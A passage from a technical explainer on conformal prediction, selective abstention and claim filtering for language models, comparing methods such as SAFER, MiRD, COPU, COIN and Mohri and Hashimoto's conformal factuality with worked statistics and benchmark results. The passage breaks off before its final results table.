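On TriviaQA, averaged over the targets tested, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that drew the same number of samples for every question. On the two tasks with longer texts, drawing a fixed number of samples produced sets of similar size but wasted more samples than a rule that stopped based on the highest quality of any answer in the set. These averages exclude targets that a single sample already met and targets that 20 samples could not meet.

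Later researchers have rerun the procedure with mixed results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, applied it to TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B and measured coverage about one and a half percentage points above each target between 68% and 75%. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, applied it to two sets of reasoning puzzles with Llama 3 8B. At a target of 80%, average coverage was only 73% on puzzles about geometric shapes and 72% on puzzles about dates. These averages are hard to reconcile with the original guarantee, but Noorani and colleagues had altered the procedure to make it comparable with their own and had only 250 puzzles of each kind, so the adaptation may be responsible.

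### Answers that the model never samples

A set made of samples cannot contain a correct answer if the model never sampled one. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference reached a fixed threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.7, five samples contained no correct answer on 13.5% of questions, and 20 samples contained none on 7.6%. At 0.5, five samples contained none on only 1.1%. Lowering the threshold thus reduced the failure rate far more than quadrupling the number of samples did, though some of the additional matches may be wrong answers.

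Hu and colleagues criticise earlier methods that assume every question's samples include a correct answer, or that discard the calibration questions whose samples don't. Discarding them limits the guarantee to questions with a correct sample. If 15% of questions have no correct sample and the rest have 90% coverage, the set contains a correct answer for only 76.5% of all questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) keeps these calibration questions for the same reason, and includes a proof that no threshold can bring the miss rate below the share of questions whose samples lack a correct answer.

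If no combination of thresholds passes its test, the procedure of Quach and colleagues returns none, which amounts to declaring the target unreachable. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) makes this decision explicit. For a given number of samples s, it counts the calibration questions for which none of the s samples is correct, then computes the highest true failure rate that is still plausible given that count. This is another form of the binomial test. Four failures in 100 questions give an upper bound of about 9%, so that s passes if the target is 10%. SAFER uses the smallest s that passes. If even the maximum s fails, it abstains from the entire task, including the questions that the model would have answered correctly.

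After sampling, SAFER filters out answers with high uncertainty, with a separate limit β on how often the filter may remove every correct answer. If α limits the sampling failures, the total miss rate is at most α + β − αβ. With both limits at 5% the bound is 9.75%, and five open models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9% on TriviaQA. (Strictly, the confidence level 1 − δ covers only the choice of s. The filter relies on conformal risk control, which bounds an average over calibration sets.)

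MiRD, a method by Hu and colleagues, estimates how often the samples contain no correct answer and adds this failure rate to the bound. It guarantees that the average miss rate is at most α plus the average of this estimate over calibration sets. With the strict match function above, 20 samples and α = 0.1, the bound is about 17.6%. MiRD sets its filter from the model's uncertainty about the reference answer on every calibration question, including those where sampling failed. This requires assuming that these uncertainties are exchangeable with those of correct answers sampled in use. That assumption is doubtful, but the failed questions can only raise the threshold, so the filter removes fewer answers than it otherwise would.

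### Adding the reference answer

COPU inserts the reference answer into the candidate set whenever the model has not sampled it. It scores each candidate by feeding the question and the candidate back to the model and multiplying the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. COPU can therefore score a correct answer that the model would hardly ever produce.

The formal description of COPU inserts the reference answer into the candidate sets of test questions, which a deployed system cannot do because it has no reference answer. Scoring the reference answer during calibration is fine, since ordinary conformal prediction does the same. But COPU's measured coverage of 90% on TriviaQA, with five samples from Llama 2 7B, includes test questions for which the experimenters supplied the correct answer, so users should expect lower coverage.

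Inserting the reference answer only during calibration would not fully solve the problem. COPU rescales each score relative to the other candidates, so adding one changes all the scores, and calibration scores would no longer be comparable with those in use. Even with a score that avoids this, the 90% coverage guarantee would apply to the set of all texts below the threshold. Nobody can list that set, and the user would see only the members that the model sampled. If the model failed to sample a correct answer on 15% of questions, coverage of the visible set could be as low as 75%.

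### An "everything else" label

Noorani and colleagues allow the set to include a special label, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not sampled. A set covers the correct answer if it lists that answer, or if the answer was not sampled and the set includes the label. This makes any coverage target reachable, since a set with all the samples and the label always covers the correct answer. Such a set is nearly useless, so the method is designed to include the label as rarely as possible.

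It decides when to do so by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next sample will be a new answer. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. In the earlier University of Tartu example, with seven samples for 1632, two for 1802 and one for 1919, the estimate is 1/10.

Each sampled answer gets a nonconformity score of one minus its estimated probability. If we scale the frequencies down to leave 10% for the missing mass, which is the probability of answers that were not sampled, the scores are 0.37 for 1632, 0.82 for 1802 and 0.91 for 1919. The label "everything else" gets two minus the missing mass, or 1.9. A threshold of 0.5 gives a set with 1632 alone, and a threshold of 0.85 adds 1802. The score for "everything else" is never below 1, so that label enters the set only after every sampled answer.

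The same idea determines how many samples to draw. The expected fall in missing mass from one more sample is about 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples. For the Tartu question this is 2/100, or two percentage points. The system stops sampling when this estimate falls below a limit. Noorani and colleagues tune the limit on separate data so that the average number of samples fits a budget. More of the budget then goes to questions where more samples are likely to help.

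They compared their method with that of Quach and colleagues, adding the label to both and using the same average number of samples. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, with answers from Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% target, their sets included the label on 16% of questions, compared with 70% for the older method. The gap was smaller on the date puzzles at a 70% target, 25% compared with 32%. When the model is weak, higher targets mean that more sets include the label. At 90% coverage on the date puzzles, 72% of their sets included it.

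GPT-4o, a stronger model, showed the same trade-off on SimpleQA, a benchmark of questions designed to provoke false answers. At a 60% target, only 4% of the sets included the label, but the sets listed 3.5 answers on average. At an 80% target, 40% of the sets included the label.

Missing mass depends on what the model is likely to produce next, which may have little to do with the truth. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The label "everything else" then gets the worst possible score, 2, even though only it covers the correct answer. Calibration against reference answers still protects coverage, but if more than a share α of calibration questions are like this, the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes the label.

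| Method | What the user can rely on | If the model never samples a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues | With confidence 1 − δ, at least 1 − ε of sets list a correct answer | The question counts as a miss, and too many misses make the target unreachable |
| SAFER | At most α + β − αβ of sets lack a correct answer | The question counts towards α, and the system abstains from the task if α is unreachable |
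| MiRD | On average, the miss rate is at most α plus the estimated sampling-failure rate | The question raises the stated bound |
| COPU | No coverage figure for the sets users actually see | The experimenters insert the answer |
| Noorani and colleagues | On average, at least 1 − α of sets list the correct answer or, if it is not among the samples, include "everything else" | The set has to include the label |

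### From a set to an abstention rule

These sets can also help a user who wants a single answer. Noorani and colleagues suggest that a system could use the size of the set to decide whether to abstain, but they do not develop the idea. In the simplest version, the system answers if the set contains exactly one distinct answer and does not include "everything else". Otherwise it abstains, including when the set is empty.

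The error bound follows in one step. If the system gives a wrong answer, the set contained that answer alone, so it contained no correct answer and coverage failed. Wrong answers are therefore a subset of coverage failures:

P(the system gives a wrong answer) ≤ P(the set fails to cover a correct answer) ≤ α

The error rate over all questions is therefore at most the coverage error, but the rate among answered questions can be higher. For sets calibrated by Learn Then Test, ε replaces α and the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. The argument does not bound COPU's error rate at level α, because COPU's coverage in use may fall below the target.

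The true error rate may be well below the bound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets contain no correct answer, and that 20 of these are empty, 50 list several wrong answers and 30 list one. If the system answers only when a set contains exactly one answer, it gives 30 wrong answers, an error rate of 3% rather than 10%.

The rule also requires sets to contain a correct answer at the target rate, although a system can keep its error rate low by abstaining on questions it cannot answer. In the example where 15% of questions have no chance of a right sample, a set of samples cannot reach 90% coverage, so the procedure of Quach and colleagues returns no thresholds. A system that recognised those questions and abstained on them would still make no errors there. The "everything else" label removes most of this problem, since a set that includes it leads to abstention and can still count as covered.

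Whether a set contains "one distinct answer" depends on how the system groups paraphrases. If it puts paraphrases of the same answer in different groups, the only harm is needless abstention. The derivation of the error bound assumes that the answers in each group are all correct or all wrong. If the system groups the correct date, 1632, with 1802, the bound can fail, because the set contains the correct date and counts as one answer, but the system may show the user 1802.

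The rule works worst on questions with several right answers. For the earlier question about European capitals, Paris, Rome and Vienna are all correct, but the system abstains if the set contains all three because they are distinct answers. The error bound still holds, since any wrong answer would still be a coverage failure, but a larger set no longer indicates that the model is uncertain. A model that knows more of the correct answers may produce more varied correct samples, which would make the system abstain more often.

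An incomplete list of references makes this worse. If Paris and Rome are both correct but only Paris is listed, calibration counts a set with Rome alone as a miss. The thresholds then become more cautious, the sets grow, and the system abstains more often on other questions. Grouping equally correct answers, as in the matching rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, would let the system answer from a set with Paris and Rome. But if the model wrongly put Geneva in the same group, the system could answer "Geneva" from a set that also contained Paris, and the set would still count as covering a correct answer.

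When a question asks for all the right answers, the meaning of the bound depends on the match function. Liechtenstein borders both Switzerland and Austria. If the match function accepts either country as a correct reply to "Which countries border Liechtenstein?", a set containing only Austria meets the coverage requirement, and the system gives half the answer without indicating that anything is missing. If the function requires both countries, the same reply counts toward the error rate that the bound limits.

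## Answering or abstaining at a chosen error rate

A system that answers only when its prediction set holds a single answer can make far fewer errors than its target allows, because the sets must first include a correct answer. A more direct method, usually called selective prediction, doesn't use sets. The model proposes one answer, and the system scores it and uses the calibration questions to measure how often answers scoring above each threshold are wrong. Whoever sets the threshold must first decide which questions count toward the error rate.

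### Two error rates

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 of them and gets 100 of those wrong. Its error rate over all questions is 100/1,000, or 10%. Its error rate among answered questions is 100/400, or 25%. The first is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The second is the probability that it is wrong, given that it answers:

error rate among answered questions = error rate over all questions / share of questions answered

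The error rate among answered questions is never smaller than the error rate over all questions, and the gap widens as the system answers less. A system that answers one question in ten and gets every one of them wrong still meets a 10% target over all questions. A system with at most 10% errors among its answers also has at most 10% errors over all questions.

### Controlling the error rate over all questions

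Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control the first rate with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss. Here the loss on a question is 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss on each question can only fall or stay the same. The rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

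(wrong answers given on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the system may give up to nine wrong answers on the calibration questions. The threshold is therefore set just above the tenth-highest score among the model's wrong calibration answers. If the model made fewer than ten mistakes, the system answers every question.

The proof resembles the one for coverage. If we also knew whether the answer to the new question was wrong, we could rank the wrong answers to all 100 questions by score. The system gives a wrong answer to the new question only if that answer scores above the tenth-highest wrong calibration answer, which puts it in the top ten of this ranking. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, and at most ten of them can have answers in the top ten, so the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to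 it is at most 10/100.

The added 1 in the rule accounts for the new question, which may itself be one of the errors. Like the n + 1 in the rank formula for prediction sets, it matters most for small calibration sets. With ten questions and α = 0.1, the rule allows no wrong answers, whereas simply keeping the observed error rate at or below 10% would allow one.

The same rule works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises, if we replace the number of wrong answers with the total loss. The proof compares the chosen threshold with the one we would pick if we also knew the new question's loss. The chosen threshold is never lower, so its loss is never higher.

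This guarantee is also marginal. If the questions are i.i.d., the scores have no ties, and the model makes many mistakes, the true error rate varies between calibration sets as much as coverage does.

### What happened with Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule in 2024 on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, so the numbers are now of historical interest. They used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which can have long answers, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, which have short ones. For both match counts, they used the version that takes less compute, which compares only the model's first answer with ten random samples. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and drew calibration sets of various sizes from the rest, ten for each size.

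The table shows results for the largest calibration sets, which have 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the paper's average error rate divided by the share of questions answered.

| Dataset and target | Score | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
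| | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% | 22.7% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
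| | Match count | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Every error rate over all questions is below its target. On Temporal Sequences, the model had to abstain nearly twice as often with log-probability as with expected match count, probably because log-probability penalises long answers whether or not they are right. The 10% target was easy to meet, since only about 12% of the model's answers were wrong when it answered nearly everything. The model judge on this dataset can miss wrong answers, so the true error rates may be up to five percentage points higher.

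On TriviaQA, no score was best at both target error rates. Using expected match count led to far fewer abstentions than log-probability at the 20% target and somewhat more at the 10% target. The test set had only 200 questions, which by itself gives the measured error rates a standard deviation of about two points.

At the 10% target on TriviaQA, the system abstained on every question when it used match count. The highest possible match count is 10, which means all ten samples match the first answer. The rule would have accepted a threshold of 10 if few enough of these unanimous answers had been wrong. So on roughly a tenth or more of the calibration questions, Gemini Pro must have given a wrong answer and repeated it in all ten samples, at least as judged by Gemini Pro itself. Repeated errors cause this failure in any system that relies on agreement. Expected match count avoided total abstention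 because its values vary even among unanimous answers, but the answers accepted with it were no more reliable than usual.

The added 1 matters when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration questions and a 10% target on TriviaQA, the rule gave an average error of 6.4% with expected match count, while using the observed error rate alone gave 12.5%. On Temporal Sequences with a 5% target, the system correctly abstained on every question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions, because a 5% target needs at least 19.

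### Why the second rate is harder to control

When Gemini Pro answered nearly every TriviaQA question, about 20% of its answers were wrong. With expected match count, the error rate among answered questions fell to 16.0% at the 20% target but rose to 20.5% at the stricter 10% target, where the system answered only a third of the questions. That third was about 70 test questions with 14 errors, so the rise could be chance, but the method doesn't rule out a real increase.

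A higher threshold can reduce both the number of wrong answers and the total number of answers, so the error rate among answered questions can rise. In the example with 400 answers, 100 of them wrong, suppose a slightly higher threshold removes 50 right answers. The error rate over all questions stays at 10%, but the rate among answered questions rises from 25% to 100/350, or 29%. Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises with the threshold, so its proof doesn't apply to the rate among answered questions. The same problem affects an older method by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), which searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that such a search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target.

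### Testing one threshold, then many

A statistical test avoids the problem because it judges each threshold separately. Suppose someone fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration labels, and the system then answers 200 calibration questions and gets 10 wrong. The target error rate is 10% among answered questions. If the questions are i.i.d. and the true error rate were exactly 10%, the number of wrong answers would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20, and the probability of 10 or fewer would be 0.008. This is below δ = 0.05, so the threshold passes, as it would with up to 12 wrong answers.

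An upper confidence bound is an equivalent way to check the threshold. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of 10 or fewer wrong answers is at least δ. Here it is 8.3%, which is below the target. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of answers. That bound is 5% + 8.7% = 13.7%, which is above the target, so the same threshold fails under it.

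Even if every answer is correct, the exact test with δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 answered calibration questions for a target error rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Hoeffding's bound requires 600 for 5%.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. If the model answers 200 questions at a given threshold, that threshold passes only with eight or fewer wrong answers, so the threshold discussed above would fail.

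Fixed-order testing, which Quach and colleagues used for their prediction sets, uses the full δ for every test. With a single threshold, the natural order is from strict to lenient. The user stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. However, the sequence can't begin with the strictest thresholds, because the model answers too few questions there to pass the test even if every answer is right, and the procedure would stop immediately. The user has to choose a sensible starting point from separate data or experience.

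Two methods from 2026 rely on this idea without following it exactly. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, chooses the most lenient threshold for which every stricter one also passes. No threshold satisfies this rule as written, because the strictest one accepts only one answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. A working version must skip the few strictest thresholds.

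Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the Bonferroni correction. Their published algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed after the first few. They justify this by saying the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. But fixed-order testing is valid because it stops at the first failure, and their algorithm doesn't. The chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate is too high may therefore exceed δ, though the excess is limited because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. Their theorem also assumes exchangeability, while the proof uses the stronger i.i.d. condition.

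### False discoveries in a batch

Other methods control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those the system gives to a batch of new questions. The share counts as zero if the system gives no answers. Gui, Jin and Ren introduced one such method, conformal alignment, in 2024.

For each new answer, the system computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the answer is wrong. The p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1), where k is the number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high as the new one. Answering whenever the p-value is at most α would be the conformal risk control rule, which controls only the error rate over all questions.

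To control the second rate, conformal alignment makes the cut-off depend on how many questions the system answers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the m new answers and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. The system then gives the k answers with the smallest p-values. With α = 0.1, it could answer 400 of 1,000 questions only if the 400th smallest p-value were at most 0.04. Errors on 4% of all 1,000 questions would be 40 wrong answers, or 10% of the 400 given, which is the target.

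Conformal alignment's result is an average over batches and calibration sets, whereas COIN and the method of Dong and Shinnou are designed to find a threshold that meets the target with probability 1 − δ. Conformal alignment also needs a batch of questions before it can decide, and its decision on one question depends on the others. It therefore suits a hospital that processes a day's reports overnight better than an assistant that must reply at once. Comparing each new answer with the whole calibration set, which Wang and colleagues object to, takes almost no compute compared with generating ten samples, because it only requires looking up a number in a sorted list.

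They also report that COIN keeps many more right answers than conformal alignment. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, COIN kept 85% of the right answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. The scoring explains at least part of this gap, because it counted any trial whose test-set error rate exceeded the target as keeping no right answers. A method that controls the average error rate and comes close to the target will exceed it in perhaps half of the trials, which would cut its score by about half.

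One of COIN's results shows how strong this effect is. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, COIN scored 92% with Hoeffding's bound and 79% with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Hoeffding's bound is always looser, so that version can't have let more answers through. It must have scored higher because its error rate exceeded the target less often.

### How much the systems still answered

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. Their score was semantic entropy over ten samples. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. These are their TriviaQA results for three of the models with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

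| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered at a 5% target | Wrong among those | Answered at a 10% target | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 52% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 94% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than Llama 3.1-8B but answered a smaller share of questions at a 5% target error rate. When the target is below a model's ordinary error rate, the share it can answer depends on both its accuracy and how well the score separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

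For Qwen2.5-3B, no threshold passed at the 5% target in 34 of the 100 splits, so its figures for that target come from the other 66. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no passing threshold in any split at this target. The paper rightly treats the lack of a passing threshold as information about the model and its score, since the correct response is then to abstain on everything.

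The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either no threshold passes or the chosen one meets the target. It doesn't ensure that a fraction 1 − δ of the thresholds that pass meet the target. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, a threshold passed for Vicuna-13B in only 14 splits, and in those the error rate on the test half averaged 5.5%. When a target is barely attainable, a threshold often passes because its calibration set happened to contain few errors. A user who gets a threshold only after trying several calibration sets therefore has reason to distrust it.

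The error rates in the table also depend heavily on the match function. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. By this rule, Qwen2.5-14B is wrong on 8.8% of questions when it answers everything. Wang and colleagues require a similarity of 0.7, and found that 19% of the answers the same model gave were wrong at a target error rate of 23%. The two papers may also differ in their prompts and in how the model wrote its answers, but a gap this large suggests that the looser rule accepts many wrong answers, since different names or dates can still be similar as text.

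With less calibration data, the tests include a larger margin for sampling error, so the system abstains more often. At a 15% target on TriviaQA, COIN's error rate was 12.6% when half of the data was used for calibration and 10.2% when a tenth was used.

### Choosing how often to answer

A user can also fix the share of questions to answer and then find out how accurate the answers are. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. To answer 60% of questions, its system ranks the calibration questions by uncertainty and sets the cut-off at about the 60th percentile. This step needs no labels, and by the usual ranking argument the probability of answering a new question is at least 60% and less than 60% plus 1/(n+1).

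Labels come in afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is right, given that the system gives it, equals

P(answers | right) × P(right) / P(answers)

Xu and colleagues use conformal arguments to bound the first factor from below and the denominator from above. For the middle factor, they substitute the share of calibration answers that were right, treating it as the model's true accuracy. If the model gets 600 of 999 calibration questions right, and the system answers half of the 999, including 450 of those 600, the formula gives about 90%. This is almost exactly the accuracy observed among the answered calibration questions, so it leaves hardly any margin for sampling error. The true accuracy could easily be lower, so the figure is better read as an estimate than a guarantee. In one check with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, measured accuracy was above the formula's value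 across a wide range of thresholds.

The score is the more original part of the method. It uses the MLP blocks, the parts of the network that researchers think store most of its factual knowledge. For each token, the method measures how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal representation, how far the representation turns from layer to layer, and whether it points in a direction typical of right or wrong answers. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines these measurements with the token's probability.

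On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy ranked Gemma's answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, as one would expect if the model repeats a misconception in every sample. The new score reached 0.86. On CommonsenseQA its advantage was negligible, at 0.72 against 0.71 for the best older score. The classifier was built using 80% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the score would do on unfamiliar questions. The score also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

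The main result is an average conditional correctness (the share of given answers that are right) of 75.0% over six datasets, the highest of the methods compared. The experiments covered answer rates from 10% to 90% and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't specify which rates or models the average includes. Without the answer rate, the figure can't be compared with Dong and Shinnou's results.

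### Which rate a user needs

Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among answered questions is the more useful one, because someone reading an answer already knows that the system did not abstain. They are right for a person consulting an assistant. If a quarter of the displayed answers are wrong, abstaining on many other questions does not make those answers more reliable.

The error rate over all questions suits an operator with a fixed flow of work. Suppose a company extracts facts from 1,000 documents a day, a clerk handles every abstention, and the company can tolerate 20 wrong entries a day in its database. Then the target is 2% of all documents, however many the system answers. Conformal risk control meets this target on average with a simple rule and a small correction, whereas a test for the error rate among answered questions needs a larger margin, and there may be no threshold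 that passes it.

A reported error rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of all questions or only of those answered. Papers should also report the share of questions answered, so that readers can calculate either rate from the other.

### What abstention costs

Neither rate measures how many right answers a system withholds. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the model would have answered 700 correctly. The system gave 300 of those answers, so it withheld 400 right answers to avoid giving 200 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measure this loss by the share of right answers that the system gives, here 300/700, or 43%, and call it power. Dong and Shinnou use the same word for the share of all questions that the system answers, which would be 40% here.

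For Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a lower target error rate meant withholding more right answers for every wrong one withheld. If about 12.3% of all answers would have been wrong without abstention, expected match count withheld 1.9 right answers for every wrong one at the 10% target and 2.8 at the 5% target. Log-probability withheld 4.6 and 6.2 at the same targets, because it separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

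These averages understate how many right answers are lost when the target is tightened from 10% to 5%. With expected match count, that step meant abstaining on a further 21.4% of questions. The error rate over all questions fell by 4.7 points, so 78% of the added abstentions (16.7 of the 21.4 points) replaced right answers. The stricter target is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, this ratio corresponds to a confidence target of 0.78.

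A stricter error target avoids some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. A pharmacist checking a dose would probably give up many more right answers to avoid one error than a trivia player would, because looking up the dose takes a minute and an error could kill. Calibration doesn't account for the harm of an error or the effort of looking up an answer, so someone has to estimate both before choosing the target error rate α. They can check the choice by counting how many right answers each stricter target would withhold on separate labelled questions.

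## Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

If a biography makes ten claims and one is false, a system that can only answer or abstain must either state the false claim or withhold the nine true ones. Claim filtering instead splits the answer into claims, scores each one and keeps only those that score above a threshold. A calibration set determines the threshold as before, but the target needs a more careful definition because an answer with many claims can be partly right.

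### What "90% correct" can mean

Suppose a system gives ten answers of ten claims each, and 90 of the 100 claims are true. The number of fully correct answers can range from zero, if every answer contains one false claim, to nine, if all ten false claims are in the same answer.

A guarantee about the share of correct claims can take three forms. Under full correctness, with probability at least 1 − α, all the claims left in the answer are true. Under partial correctness, with probability at least 1 − α, at least a fraction a of the remaining claims are true. The third form keeps the expected share of false claims at or below α, where the share is calculated for each answer's remaining claims and then averaged over answers.

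| | One false claim in every answer | One wholly false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with every claim true | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with at least 90% of claims true | 100% | 90% |
| Average share of false claims | 10% | 10% |

If answers are fully correct with probability at least 1 − α, the average share of false claims is at most α, because that share is 0 in a fully correct answer and at most 1 in any other. The reverse doesn't hold, because the average can be 5% when every answer has one false claim among twenty. But if the average is 5%, at most 10% of answers can have half or more of their claims false.

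Longer answers are less likely to be fully correct. If each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is fully correct 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims is fully correct 21% of the time. In both cases, 5% of the claims are false on average.

Conformal risk control can limit some averages, but it can't directly limit the average share of false claims among those that remain, because that share can rise when a higher threshold removes a true claim. Dividing the number of false claims that remain by the number of claims in the original answer solves this problem, but the result is easy to misread. If an answer of ten claims is cut to two and one of those is false, the result is 10%, although half of the claims the user reads are false.

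It also matters whether the average is over answers or over claims. Suppose one answer has 91 true claims and nine others have a single false claim each. Then 91% of all claims are true, but nine of the ten users get only a false claim.

### An answer that represents a set

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) aim for full correctness. They let a single output represent the set of all statements that entail it, so they don't have to list every text below the threshold.

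Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, with the reference answer "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The prediction set for the output "Kentucky" contains every statement that entails it, including the reference answer and every other more precise location in that state. An output is correct exactly when the reference answer entails it, that is, when the reference answer is in the output's set. The probability that the set contains the reference answer is therefore the probability that the output is correct, and the system never has to write the set down.

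An answer's set contains every statement that entails it, so making the answer vaguer enlarges the set. Every statement that entails "Kentucky" also entails "the United States", as do many other statements. An empty answer claims nothing, so every statement entails it and its set always contains the reference. The system can make the model's full answer less specific in steps until it is empty, and calibration determines how many steps it must take.

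Removing claims is a practical way to make an answer less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for every step:

1. Write an answer to the question.
2. Split the answer into small, independent claims.
3. Give each claim a score that should be higher if the claim is more likely to be true.
4. Remove the claims whose scores are too low.
5. Merge the remaining claims into a readable text, or say that the system doesn't know enough if none remain.

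The main score is claim frequency, which is how often a claim appears in five more answers that GPT-4 writes to the same question. Another score, which takes less compute, is the confidence between 0 and 1 that GPT-4 states for each claim while splitting the answer into claims.

The guarantee covers the list of remaining claims. It applies to the merged text only if merging neither adds nor removes a claim, and a language model may do either even when instructed not to. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to find the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ and evaluated the middle term wrongly. The filter removed that step and the false total that followed from it. The merged text then gave the sum as i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but does not appear in the original solution. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the user the separate claims alongside the merged text, so that the user can check for such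 additions.

### Calibrating with nine answers

To calibrate the threshold, someone labels every claim in the calibration answers as true or false. If the system keeps only claims that score strictly above the threshold, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from an answer is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. This is the answer's nonconformity score, and the threshold is again the nonconformity score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so its nonconformity score is a value below every possible claim score.

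Take nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, with each claim scored by the number of the five samples that support it. Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in the nine answers have scores of

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5.

The required rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 4. The system therefore keeps only claims that score above 4, those found in all five samples. A new answer is fully correct after filtering if its highest-scoring false claim scores 4 or less. By the usual ranking argument, the probability of this is at least 80%.

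With α = 0.3, the rank would be 7 and the threshold 3, so claims found in four samples would also survive. With α = 0.1, the rank would be 9 and the threshold 5. No claim can score above 5, so the system would remove every claim from every answer. The threshold would be this high because one calibration answer contains a false claim that GPT-4 repeated in all five samples. With only nine calibration answers, the minimum for a 10% target, a single such error is enough to set the threshold at 5.

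The nine answers give only nine scores, even if they contain 90 labelled claims, because claims within an answer are related and the exchangeability assumption applies to whole question-and-answer pairs. Claim filtering therefore needs as many calibration questions as the methods for short answers, and far more labels.

The whole-number scores in this example also make the threshold coarse. Moving it from 3 to 4 removes every claim found in exactly four samples. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties between these claims with GPT-4's stated confidence, so that calibration can remove some and keep others.

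### GPT-4's results on three datasets

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their tests in the winter of 2023–24, so their results are for a model that is now old. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (competition problems). They labelled the claims by hand, checking them with Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect.

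To measure the effect of filtering, they tested each answer with a threshold calibrated on the other 49. These are the approximate results with claim frequency as the score:

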